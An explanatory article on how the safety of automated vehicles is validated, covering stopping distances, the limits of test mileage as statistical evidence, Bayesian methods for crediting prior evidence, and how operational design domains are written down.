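# Scenario-based safety validation of automated vehicles and what it teaches about situations never tested

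## The question a safety assessor has to answer

Scenario-based safety validation is a method for judging whether a driverless car is safe enough for public roads. Engineers write *scenarios*, each describing how a traffic situation unfolds over time, including the road, the actors, their actions, and conditions such as light and rain. They put the car through these scenarios in simulation, on test tracks and on real streets, and use the results to argue how it will behave in ordinary traffic. Manufacturers base part of their case for release on these tests, and approval authorities check that case. The judgment is hard because the car will later meet situations that no test contained, and whoever approves the release is accountable for those as well.

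### What the system does, and at which levels

A safety assessor evaluates the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. The system usually works in four stages, repeated many times a second. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, instead divides the task by time into steering and braking corrections, which happen over milliseconds, and choices such as when to overtake, which happen over seconds. Choosing the destination is not part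 of the driving task.

Many cars on sale automate some of this without having an ADS. The usual scale, from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, which uses an older wording of the scale, distinguishes the upper levels by what the human still has to do. A Level 3 system relies on a person to respond when it requests help. A Level 4 system can manage even if nobody responds, and a Level 5 system can do so in all conditions that a human driver could manage. Driverless taxis are Level 4. The driver of a Level 2 car may notice a pedestrian that the system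 has missed, but an empty taxi has nobody aboard to do this.

### A child behind a parked car

Take a car travelling at 25 mph along a street with parked cars on both sides. A child steps out from between two of them. Suppose that the ADS needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². These numbers are illustrative and describe no real vehicle. The stopping distance is the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance:

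*d = v·t + v² / 2a*

At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the car travels 5.6 m before the brakes act and 8.9 m while braking, about 14.5 m in all. At 17 mph it needs about 8 m. If the child appears 10 m ahead, the slower car stops with 2 m to spare, while the faster one hits her at nearly 18 mph. Whether she is seriously injured depends mostly on the speed the planner set before she was visible.

In a very similar crash on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation and reported that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. Education Week (2026) quoted the company as saying that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under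 6 mph before contact. At the illustrative braking rate, a car travelling at 6 mph needs only another half metre to stop.

### Why there is no complete specification to test against

Testing normally means comparing a product with its specification. For the brakes in the example, an engineer can specify that on command they must slow the car at 7 m/s² or more on dry asphalt. But perception relies mainly on neural networks that engineers train on examples. Salay and Czarnecki ask in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" ISO 26262, the standard that deals with faults in vehicle electronics, assumes that engineers specify a component's safety requirements completely and then verify the component against them. A specification is valuable to an assessor because it covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, including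 those nobody has tried, whereas a training set is finite. Engineers turned to machine learning largely because they could not write down the rule for "pedestrian", and without that rule they have nothing complete to verify against. Successful training does not verify the network, because it shows only that the network fits the examples it learned from.

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) grants that the training data implicitly serves as a specification. Engineers want a component that detects everything that matters to the car's control decisions and nothing else, but neither that requirement nor the training data has a precise mathematical form. Some narrower properties do have one, for example that a slight disturbance of the image should not change the output, but a detector could satisfy that property and still miss every child in a dark coat.

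Correct behavior is harder to specify for a learned component than for the whole car. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a minimal braking system in which a learned pedestrian detector feeds a conventional brake controller. The safety requirements on the combined system are explicit enough for a simulator to check, so an assessor can often judge whether the car did well in a given run without knowing what the detector should have reported for each frame. This is a major reason to test scenarios instead of components.

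*Safe AI* (2022) considers heavy traffic in which human drivers mix with automated cars from several makers, all following different norms. Nobody can define the desirable behaviour for every possible set of conditions in such traffic, and the paper calls such shortfalls "semantic gaps". The acceptance criteria are therefore incomplete too, so a car may pass every test and still do the wrong thing in a situation for which nobody wrote a criterion.

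### Two claims that sound alike

An assessor who approves a car may be making either of these claims:

- **The every-situation claim:** in every situation within the domain, the vehicle behaves acceptably.
- **The rate claim:** the rate of harm over real driving is below a limit.

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system (ADS) is the stated conditions of road, weather, traffic, speed and place in which the system is designed to work. An annex to the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires an ADS to perform the driving task in "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its ODD. A footnote to that annex gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

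Neither claim implies the other, as two imaginary cars show. Suppose the limit is one struck pedestrian per million miles. Car A's only flaw is that when a child steps out against low sun, it does not detect her and does not brake. This happens once in ten million miles, so the car's rate is a tenth of the limit. Car A therefore meets the rate claim but not the every-situation claim.

Car B has no such flaw. It keeps to the 25 mph limit and brakes at full force within half a second of any child coming into view, and the assessor has agreed that this is acceptable. But five times in every million miles, a child on its streets steps out too close for it to stop, and it hits the child. That is five times the harm limit, even though the car behaves acceptably in every situation. Moving Car B to a district with fewer parked cars would lower the rate without any change to its software.

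One way to restore the link is to define "acceptable" as "hits nobody". The every-situation claim would then imply a rate of zero, but no car at normal speed could meet that standard, because a child can always appear two metres ahead. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) sets the safety goal "Collisions with vulnerable road users must be prevented" in a worked example with the same parked cars and hidden pedestrian. That goal is reasonable for a designer, but every car on the road would fail if it were used as the pass/fail criterion, the rule that decides whether behaviour in a test was acceptable.

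Regulators require less. Under the 2022 European text, a car in town must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, for car speeds up to 60 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden, the car only has to cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. (The European Commission has since amended the text through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).) On a literal reading of the rule for hidden pedestrians, a car that arrives at 25 mph and hits the child at 12 mph passes, while a car that arrives at 17 mph and hits her at 6 mph fails, although the second collision is less severe. An assessor therefore needs to know the pass criterion to interpret a test result.

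The standard now spreading internationally can be read as making either of the two claims. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft UN rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the draft regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. The comparison with a careful driver could be about a single event, such as whether that driver would have avoided hitting the child, or about crash rates. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the official guidance that treats the careful driver as a general concept and does not presume that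 any one way of applying it is better.

The Santa Monica collision shows how much the answer depends on how the question is read. Waymo compared its car with a model of a fully attentive human driver, which is an argument about one event. If such a comparison covers only braking, it leaves out the approach, and a careful driver who saw double-parked cars and a crossing guard might have come down that street more slowly. The European text requires this kind of anticipation around hidden pedestrians. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that this was the second contact between a Waymo car and a child in federal records, but calculating a rate also requires the amount of driving over which the two contacts occurred.

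An assessor needs both claims. A car with a good rate can still have a flaw whose victims are all of one kind, as with Car A. The every-situation claim, at least in its legal form, covers only reasonably foreseeable situations, whereas the deaths-per-hour rate also includes deaths that nobody foresaw.

### Three ways to reach a situation nobody has tested

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) describes assurance as reducing uncertainty about whether an automated driving system (ADS) "will behave acceptably safely in all relevant situations". An assessor can reduce this uncertainty for untested situations in broadly three ways, each of which rests on an assumption.

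In sampling, the assessor observes situations in proportion to how often they occur in real driving and infers the overall rate of harm, much as a pollster infers a vote. This assumes that future driving resembles the sample and that the software stays the same. Sampling tests the rate claim directly, but it is weak on any particular rare case. A sample that happens to contain no children in low sun, for example, provides almost no evidence about them. Sampling also requires a great deal of driving. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and an average of 25 mph, there is about one death per 250 million miles, so road mileage alone cannot prove safety before release.

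The assessor sorts situations into kinds and tests some of each kind. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, sorts camera images for pedestrian detection into slices such as night, glare, motion blur, dense crowds and people close to or partly behind vehicles. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, note that an operational design domain states where a car may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They list 21 behaviours, from lane changes to avoiding pedestrians, and cross them with road and weather conditions to get families of scenarios. They present the list as illustrative.

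Grouping assumes that the members of a group behave alike and that no group is missing, and either assumption can be wrong. Hüger's prototype recognises the "behind a vehicle" slice when a person's outline lies near or across a vehicle's, so it cannot recognise a completely hidden child until she steps out. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a European Commission proposal for the UN guidance would judge coverage by environment, behaviour, scenario type and traffic rules together, and states that none of these can document coverage alone. The 2022 European text sensibly says that the values manufacturers choose for critical scenarios should not be limited to those already on record.

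In a **proof**, the assessor states assumptions and derives what follows from them. For example, by the stopping-distance formula, if a car travelling at 25 mph reacts within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², and no child appears less than 14.5 m ahead, the car hits no child on any street, tested or not. An engineer can also use the formula to find the speed that allows the car to stop within 10 m, which is just under 20 mph. No amount of sampling gives a conclusion that general. But the 0.5-second reaction depends on the learned detector noticing the child, which cannot be proved from a specification where none exists. Someone has to measure it by sampling, so the result again depends on sampling's assumption.

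The three therefore have to work together, and the draft UN rules take a similar approach. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed tests with pass/fail limits than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

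### The order of the work

1. Set a target and work out what road miles can show about it (sampling).
2. Define where and when the car may drive (grouping).
3. Look for hazards that arise with nothing broken, the subject of the SOTIF standard (grouping).
4. Write the scenarios in a form that a machine can run (grouping).
5. Search simulations for the members of a group that fail (grouping, under attack).
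6. Turn simulated failures into a crash rate (sampling).
7. Estimate how much nobody has yet seen (sampling).
8. Prove what the stated assumptions allow (proof).
9. Decide on release, then watch the fleet (all three).
10. Ask which of these steps carry over to general-purpose AI.

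## What miles driven can and cannot show

The simplest way to test the rate claim is to drive the car in real traffic and count the harm. Suppose the car must be involved in no more deaths per mile than human drivers are. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, used that rate as a benchmark to calculate how many miles a test would need. It concluded that no developer could drive that far before release. Ten years later, Waymo's driverless taxis have covered almost exactly the shortest distance the study calculated for deaths, but they did so after release.

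### The failure-free bound

Let *F* be the probability that someone dies in a crash during any one mile of driving, and let *R* = 1 − *F* be the probability that nobody does. If *F* is the same for every mile, and one mile has no influence on the next, the car completes *n* miles without a death with probability *Rⁿ*. A car that is exactly at the limit might get through such a test by luck, and *Rⁿ* is the chance of that. The tester decides how small this chance must be. Setting it equal to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level, and solving for *n* gives

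*n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)*

At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3, and for small *F* the denominator is about −*F*. The result is *n* ≈ 3/*F*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, after *n* miles without a death, the tester can put an upper limit of 3/*n* on the rate.

For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The required distance depends on the chosen confidence level, rising to about 420 million miles at 99% and falling to about 64 million at 50%. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, but at that level a car whose death rate is exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

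The indicative EU limit, about one death per 250 million miles at 25 mph, is even harder to verify, because a tester would need 750 million miles without a death. The same arithmetic gives a rough first estimate of a validation target under the SOTIF standard.

Even a car twice as safe as the average driver has only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the general version of the formula raises the required total to about 435 million miles, and a second death raises it to about 580 million. So 275 million miles is a minimum, and it is enough only for a lucky or extremely safe fleet.

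### Measuring a rate that is not zero

A fleet that drives far enough will be involved in deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it must drive to measure its fatality rate to within 20%. If the fleet records *x* deaths, chance moves that count by about √*x* in either direction. The relative uncertainty at 95% confidence is 1.96/√*x*, which falls to 0.2 when *x* reaches 96. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the 100-car fleet. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many deaths. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther to record the same number of deaths.

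Policymakers may care less about the exact rate than about whether the car beats human drivers. Suppose that its true rate, *λ₁*, is 20% below the human rate, *λ₀*. The tester accepts a 5% risk of declaring a car better when it is not, and wants an 80% chance of recognising one that is. Statisticians call this second figure the power of the test. The required distance is

*n = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²*

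where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution for 95% and 80%. This comes to just over 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet. Over that distance one would expect about 124 deaths at the human rate and 99 at the car's rate, and chance moves counts of this size by ten or so. At 5 billion miles, the power is only 50%, so the test would miss a car that is 20% better half the time.

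The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so small improvements take an extremely large number of miles to demonstrate. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. A very large improvement would take far fewer, which matters for the Waymo figures below.

The outlook is much better for injuries and crashes, because they are more frequent. These are the distances in Kalra and Paddock's examples, using human rates per 100 million miles:

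| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event, and so a rate no higher than the human one (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

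A low injury rate for an ADS is good evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths. Human driving produces about 70 reported injuries for every death, but an ADS need not share that ratio. Car A from the previous section, for example, never brakes for the children it fails to detect, so its few collisions would be unusually severe.

The human benchmark is uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures may miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The fatality rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They treated the benchmark as exact to keep their mileage figures low, so a proper comparison of two uncertain rates would need more miles than the table shows.

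Software engineers met this obstacle long before driverless taxis existed. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone could not establish the failure rates people want from the most critical software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) summarise the conclusion in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*: some systems must be so reliable that a failure-free test long enough to show it is infeasible. By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

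### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its public data hub, Waymo estimates that they had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death (94.82% fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

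The underlying counts follow from these two figures. If *E* is the number of crashes expected of human drivers and *O* is the number Waymo had, then *O* = 0.0518*E* and *E* − *O* = 55, which gives about 58 expected crashes and 3 observed. The percentages for individual cities imply that one of the three was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

Three is a small count, so chance could have changed it by a large percentage. An exact Poisson interval, the usual method for counts of rare events, runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes at 95% confidence. Compared with the benchmark of 58, that puts Waymo's rate 85% to 99% below the human one. This calculation treats the 58 as exact, although it is also an estimate, but the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the difference to disappear.

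Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. Police reports miss some human crashes. Waymo doesn't correct for this in the serious-injury category, so that comparison, if anything, favours the human drivers. It does correct the figure for injuries of any severity, where it reports an 82% reduction. Waymo cannot match the benchmark to the hours its taxis drive, because the mileage data are annual averages. This matters because human crash rates are higher late at night.

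The pedestrian figure is the most relevant to the child between parked cars. Waymo had 7 crashes that involved a pedestrian and a reported injury, against 93 expected. The same interval method gives a reduction of roughly 84% to 97%. This category includes collisions like the one in Santa Monica, with reported minor injuries, but it does not separate children from adults. The reduction is smaller for some other types of crash. In front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, Waymo had 88 injury crashes against 169 expected, a reduction of 48%.

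On surface streets in these cities, the fleet as a whole has had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, and the benchmark's known weaknesses look too small to do so. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 161 million miles to demonstrate a 20% reduction in injuries. Waymo has driven more than that, and its reduction is several times larger.

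### What that record leaves open

These miles do not establish the fatality rate. Waymo counts deaths within the serious-injury category and publishes no separate figure for them on the hub, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The three crashes are also not a firm upper limit on fatal crashes, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" for this category when it cannot get the police report in time.

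The US death rate for 2013 implies about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would still fall just short of the 275 million miles that the failure-free bound requires, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. A fleet driving ten million miles a week would need more than twenty years to detect a 20% improvement in that rate. Waymo's indirect evidence comes from simulations in which it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its own system for one of the vehicles. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the vehicle that had to respond.

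Comparisons with national figures also have to use matching units. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 such crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts its own crashed vehicles should compare its rate with the 3.3 figure, because using 1.9 would make its fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

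The benchmark reflects actual human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing human drivers, but the draft UN rules require the performance of a competent and careful driver. Waymo explains that it cannot turn its model of an attentive driver into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover. The 95% figure therefore cannot show that the fleet meets the stricter standard.

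The record also covers only certain places. Waymo leaves freeway miles out of its comparison because it has too few of them, and none of its five areas gets much snow. The evidence is also stronger in some cities than in others. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but its cars have driven only 8.6 million miles there. With zero crashes over that distance, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. Los Angeles also had no such crashes, but over 67 million miles. The limit there is 0.045 against a benchmark of 0.15, so the data support a crash rate below the human one.

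Waymo did this analysis itself and chose the outcomes and the benchmark. However, outside researchers can repeat the calculation, because Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download, and the crashes come from reports it must by law file with NHTSA. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent-model cars. Using insurance claims reduces the worry about police reports, but the study is not a fully independent check because Waymo took part in it.

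Waymo drove all 271.3 million of these miles after deciding that its cars could drive without anyone at the wheel, so the miles cannot have justified that decision. Waymo itself bases release on its safety case and uses the hub to check afterwards whether the decision was right. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Waymo's first published comparison with human drivers covered 7.1 million rider-only miles. At today's benchmark, human drivers would have had one or two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even a record of none would have been weak evidence.

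Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road miles with simulation, accelerated testing and scenario tests. They also suggested running pilot studies before widespread use, with regulators adapting the rules as evidence came in. But people on the streets during a pilot bear the risk while that evidence is gathered, so an assessor still needs a reason to let the pilot start.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

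The failure-free bound doesn't account for what the developer knew before road testing, so a company that has run extensive simulations and verified a backup braking system has to drive as far as one that has done neither. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues offer the main reply to Kalra and Paddock, a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author, helped state the original problem in 1993.

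In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses uncertainty about the car's failure rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the rate is below the limit. The classical 95% figure means only that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, though people often misread it as the probability that the rate is below the limit.

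The difficulty is choosing the prior. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, and an assessor who picks a curve for mathematical convenience may introduce assumptions that no evidence supports. The conservative method requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this goal". Infinitely many distributions fit that belief, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest final confidence that the rate is within the limit. For a test without deaths, under that distribution, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal has a rate just above the limit, where road testing is least likely to expose it.

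In the worked example, the engineering goal *ε* is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than human drivers. The assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the car meets this goal, and wants to be 95% sure of something weaker, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers (*p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile). In terms of odds, the assessor starts at 9 to 1 and has to reach 19 to 1, so driving must multiply the odds by 19/9. After *n* miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of *e* raised to the power (*p* − *ε*)*n*. Therefore

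*n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles*

which is a quarter of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure at the start has to move the odds from 1 to 9 up to 19 to 1, and that takes 476 million miles, considerably more than the classical test. The two methods break even when the assessor starts out about 50% sure.

The reduction in road miles thus comes from the prior, so the case for release is only as good as the reasons for that prior. An assessor who began 95% sure would need no road miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from safety subsystems that do not depend on machine learning and are simple enough to verify by conventional means. In the example of the child, this might be a separate unit that brakes for any solid object in the car's path without having to recognise it as a person. An assessor could look at how often similar systems, verified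 in the same way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Even so, evidence gathered before road testing would have to be very strong to justify 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. The 2019 paper describes justifying sufficiently strong priors as an unsolved problem.

The method also cannot support a claim that the car is better than the goal, however many miles it drives without a death, because the assessor's belief concerns only whether the car meets the goal.

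### What a single failure costs

The method no longer saves miles after a death. In the example above, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million for the classical test. The increase comes from the method's worst-case reasoning. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the most pessimistic prior is that a car meeting the goal would be at that limit and would almost never have a death. The death is then strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. With 43 deaths, roughly what a successful fleet might accumulate over several billion miles, their method needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, while the classical test needs 5 billion.

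The amount of detail in failure records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks the car's planned path many times on each trip and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking for a plastic bag or by allowing a path that would hit a child, but some logs record only that it failed and not in which of these ways.

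As long as there are no failures, assessors with detailed and coarse logs need the same number of correct decisions. But in one of the paper's cases, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor whose log shows which kind of failure it was needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence that the monitor meets its target, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that something went wrong. That figure assumes evidence that neither kind of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. Without such evidence, the better-informed assessor can never regain confidence. For all this assessor knows, a monitor that met its target might never make that kind of error, so a single one is enough to show that this monitor does not meet it.

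The assessor with less information therefore ends up more confident, although both use a method designed to be cautious. To correct this, Salako and Muhammad propose working through every combination of failure types that could produce the coarse count and taking the lowest resulting confidence. Detailed logs can be hard to produce. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking before deciding whether it was a mistake. The paper's numbers are also per decision of one component, and nobody has yet converted them into deaths per mile. But they give a regulator good reason to ask for more than total miles and total failures.

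### New software and new cities

Every calculation so far assumes a constant failure rate, which requires the same car in the same conditions, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions, explaining that splitting the data would leave too little for each version and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Pooling is sensible for measuring the overall effect of the service, but the data includes no miles from the version that will be released next month.

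In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues calculate how far an old version's miles count toward validating a new one. Suppose version A has covered 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence in the example above, and the developer replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed from scratch.

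That last result, in which extra evidence about A seems to have made the task harder, comes from different starting beliefs about A and B. The assessor started with 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A, and a 20% doubt takes many miles to remove. The same calculation applies when unchanged software moves to another city, with the assessor judging how similar the two cities are. In both cases, the value of the 69 million miles depends on a judgment that the miles cannot provide. When the software changes, the developer has to support that judgment by comparing the versions, for example on the same simulated scenarios.

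A steady trend of improvement does not show that a vehicle is safe. Developers have often cited falling numbers of disengagements, when a human test driver takes over from the system. Zhao and colleagues fitted several standard models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's tests in California, with 528 disengagements. After correcting the models for their past errors, they predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next disengagement. Such forecasts help a company plan its tests, but Zhao and colleagues reject them as safety evidence because an update can make the car much worse, and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, because test drivers who have learned to trust a good system may be slower to take over when it makes a mistake.

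### Miles that are not independent

The formulas also assume that each mile is an independent trial, like a coin toss. Real failures often come in clusters because the conditions that cause them last for a while. Car A's failures would cluster on clear winter afternoons, when the sun is low. A fleet of these cars could drive many miles over a summer without a single failure. Adding more cars would not help, since they would all run the same software in the same summer light.

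Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine what happens when an assessor allows for the possibility that test results are correlated. Besides the usual failure rate, their model includes the probability that a failure in one mile is followed by another in the next. Failures cluster if this probability is higher than the usual failure rate. The assessor only has to state how likely clustering is, without knowing whether it occurs.

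In the vehicle example, the claim is again that the car is about as safe as a human driver. As the fleet drives without a death, confidence in the claim rises at first, then falls after a long enough run. A perfect record over an enormous distance may mean that the car is very safe, or that it is unsafe and has met only easy conditions. Under the worst-case prior, the second explanation eventually becomes more likely. A few isolated failures can remove the problem because they are evidence against clustering, and confidence can then approach certainty as further safe miles accumulate. Consecutive failures instead increase the mileage needed.

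This is a worst-case result, and it does not mean that a clean record counts against a company. Salako and Muhammad find in a similar model that the simple formulas remain a good approximation for longer when the assessor has strong reasons to believe that the trials are independent. Those reasons have to come from the variety of the driving, so an assessor who wants to use total mileage as evidence needs to know where, when and in what weather the fleet drove.

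## Defining where the vehicle may drive

A fleet's driving record is evidence only about the conditions in which the fleet drove, and the developer chooses most of those conditions in advance. The developer writes them down as the operational design domain (ODD). SAE defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function", including road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

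### How the boundary limits the claim

The every-situation claim covers only situations within the ODD, so the developer can make it easier to support by narrowing the ODD. Car A, which fails to detect children against low sun, would satisfy the claim if its ODD excluded the hours when the sun is low. This would make children safer by keeping the car parked during those hours, without improving its software.

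This works only if the car really stays inside its domain. Let *q* be the share of its miles that it drives outside, and let *r_in* and *r_out* be its rates of harm per mile on each side of the boundary. Its overall rate is

*r = (1 − q) · r_in + q · r_out*

Suppose a car drives 0.1% of its miles outside its operational design domain (ODD) and is a thousand times as dangerous per mile there. About half the harm it causes then happens outside the ODD, and tests inside the ODD give no information about that half.

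The developer also can't exclude every inconvenient situation. An ODD that ruled out "children who step out less than ten metres ahead" would be useless, because the car can't detect the child until she appears. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the international standard ISO 34503, requires developers to define ODD attributes so that the system can be aware of them. Low sun meets this requirement, since the car can calculate the sun's position from the time and its own location.

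The draft distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, which is everything the car may meet where it is deployed. A developer can restrict the ODD by editing a document, but not the target domain, which depends on the city. According to the draft, no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so the car needs a way to cope when it is outside its ODD.

### Writing one down

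Two developers who both write "good weather" may mean different things, so standards bodies have drawn up common lists of attributes. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, sorts these attributes into three groups for BSI, the British standards body. Scenery covers whatever does not move, such as road types, junctions, school zones and road surface condition. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, airborne particles and radio connections. Dynamic elements cover other road users, including parked vehicles and animals, and the car's own speed. The final ISO 34503 uses the same three groups (Connected Automated Driving, *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles*, 2023), and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying it.

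The attributes have units where possible. Khastgir suggests five bands for rain: light (under 2.5 mm per hour), moderate (up to 7.6), heavy (up to 50), violent (up to 100) and cloudburst (above 100). An ODD that allows a broad category also allows everything under it. If it simply allows "rain", it includes cloudbursts, so a developer whose car can handle only light rain has to specify light rain.

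Here is a short ODD for a car that drives on the street with the hidden child. All its limits are illustrative.

| | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped minor roads with limits up to 25 mph, including school zones; dry or wet asphalt | Motorways; road works; ice; water deeper than 5 cm |
| Environment | Daylight; night with street lighting; rain up to 7.6 mm per hour; wind up to 15 m/s | Heavier rain; snow; fog |
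| Dynamic elements | Moving and parked vehicles, cyclists, animals, pedestrians of any age | Crowds that fill the roadway |
| The car's own speed | Up to 25 mph, but only 17 mph beside parked cars in a school zone | Anything faster |

The speed limit in the last row depends on two other attributes. A yes-or-no checklist cannot express such a condition, so Khastgir also shows ODDs written as sentences. The condition matters here because it cuts the car's stopping distance by almost half on the stretches where a child is most likely to appear.

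Even a careful author can omit a limit when writing an ODD. One of Khastgir's examples is an ODD for a trial of driverless vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Its checklist excludes flooded surfaces and allows standing water in "small depths only", without giving a depth. The version written in sentences allows standing water without any limit. Engineers would have to guess the permitted depth from the checklist, and might not know there was a limit if they had only the sentences.

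The illustrative ODD does not mention hail or fallen trees. Its author has to state whether unlisted conditions are permitted or excluded. Excluding them is the safer default, but the car can enforce this only when it recognises that a condition is unlisted.

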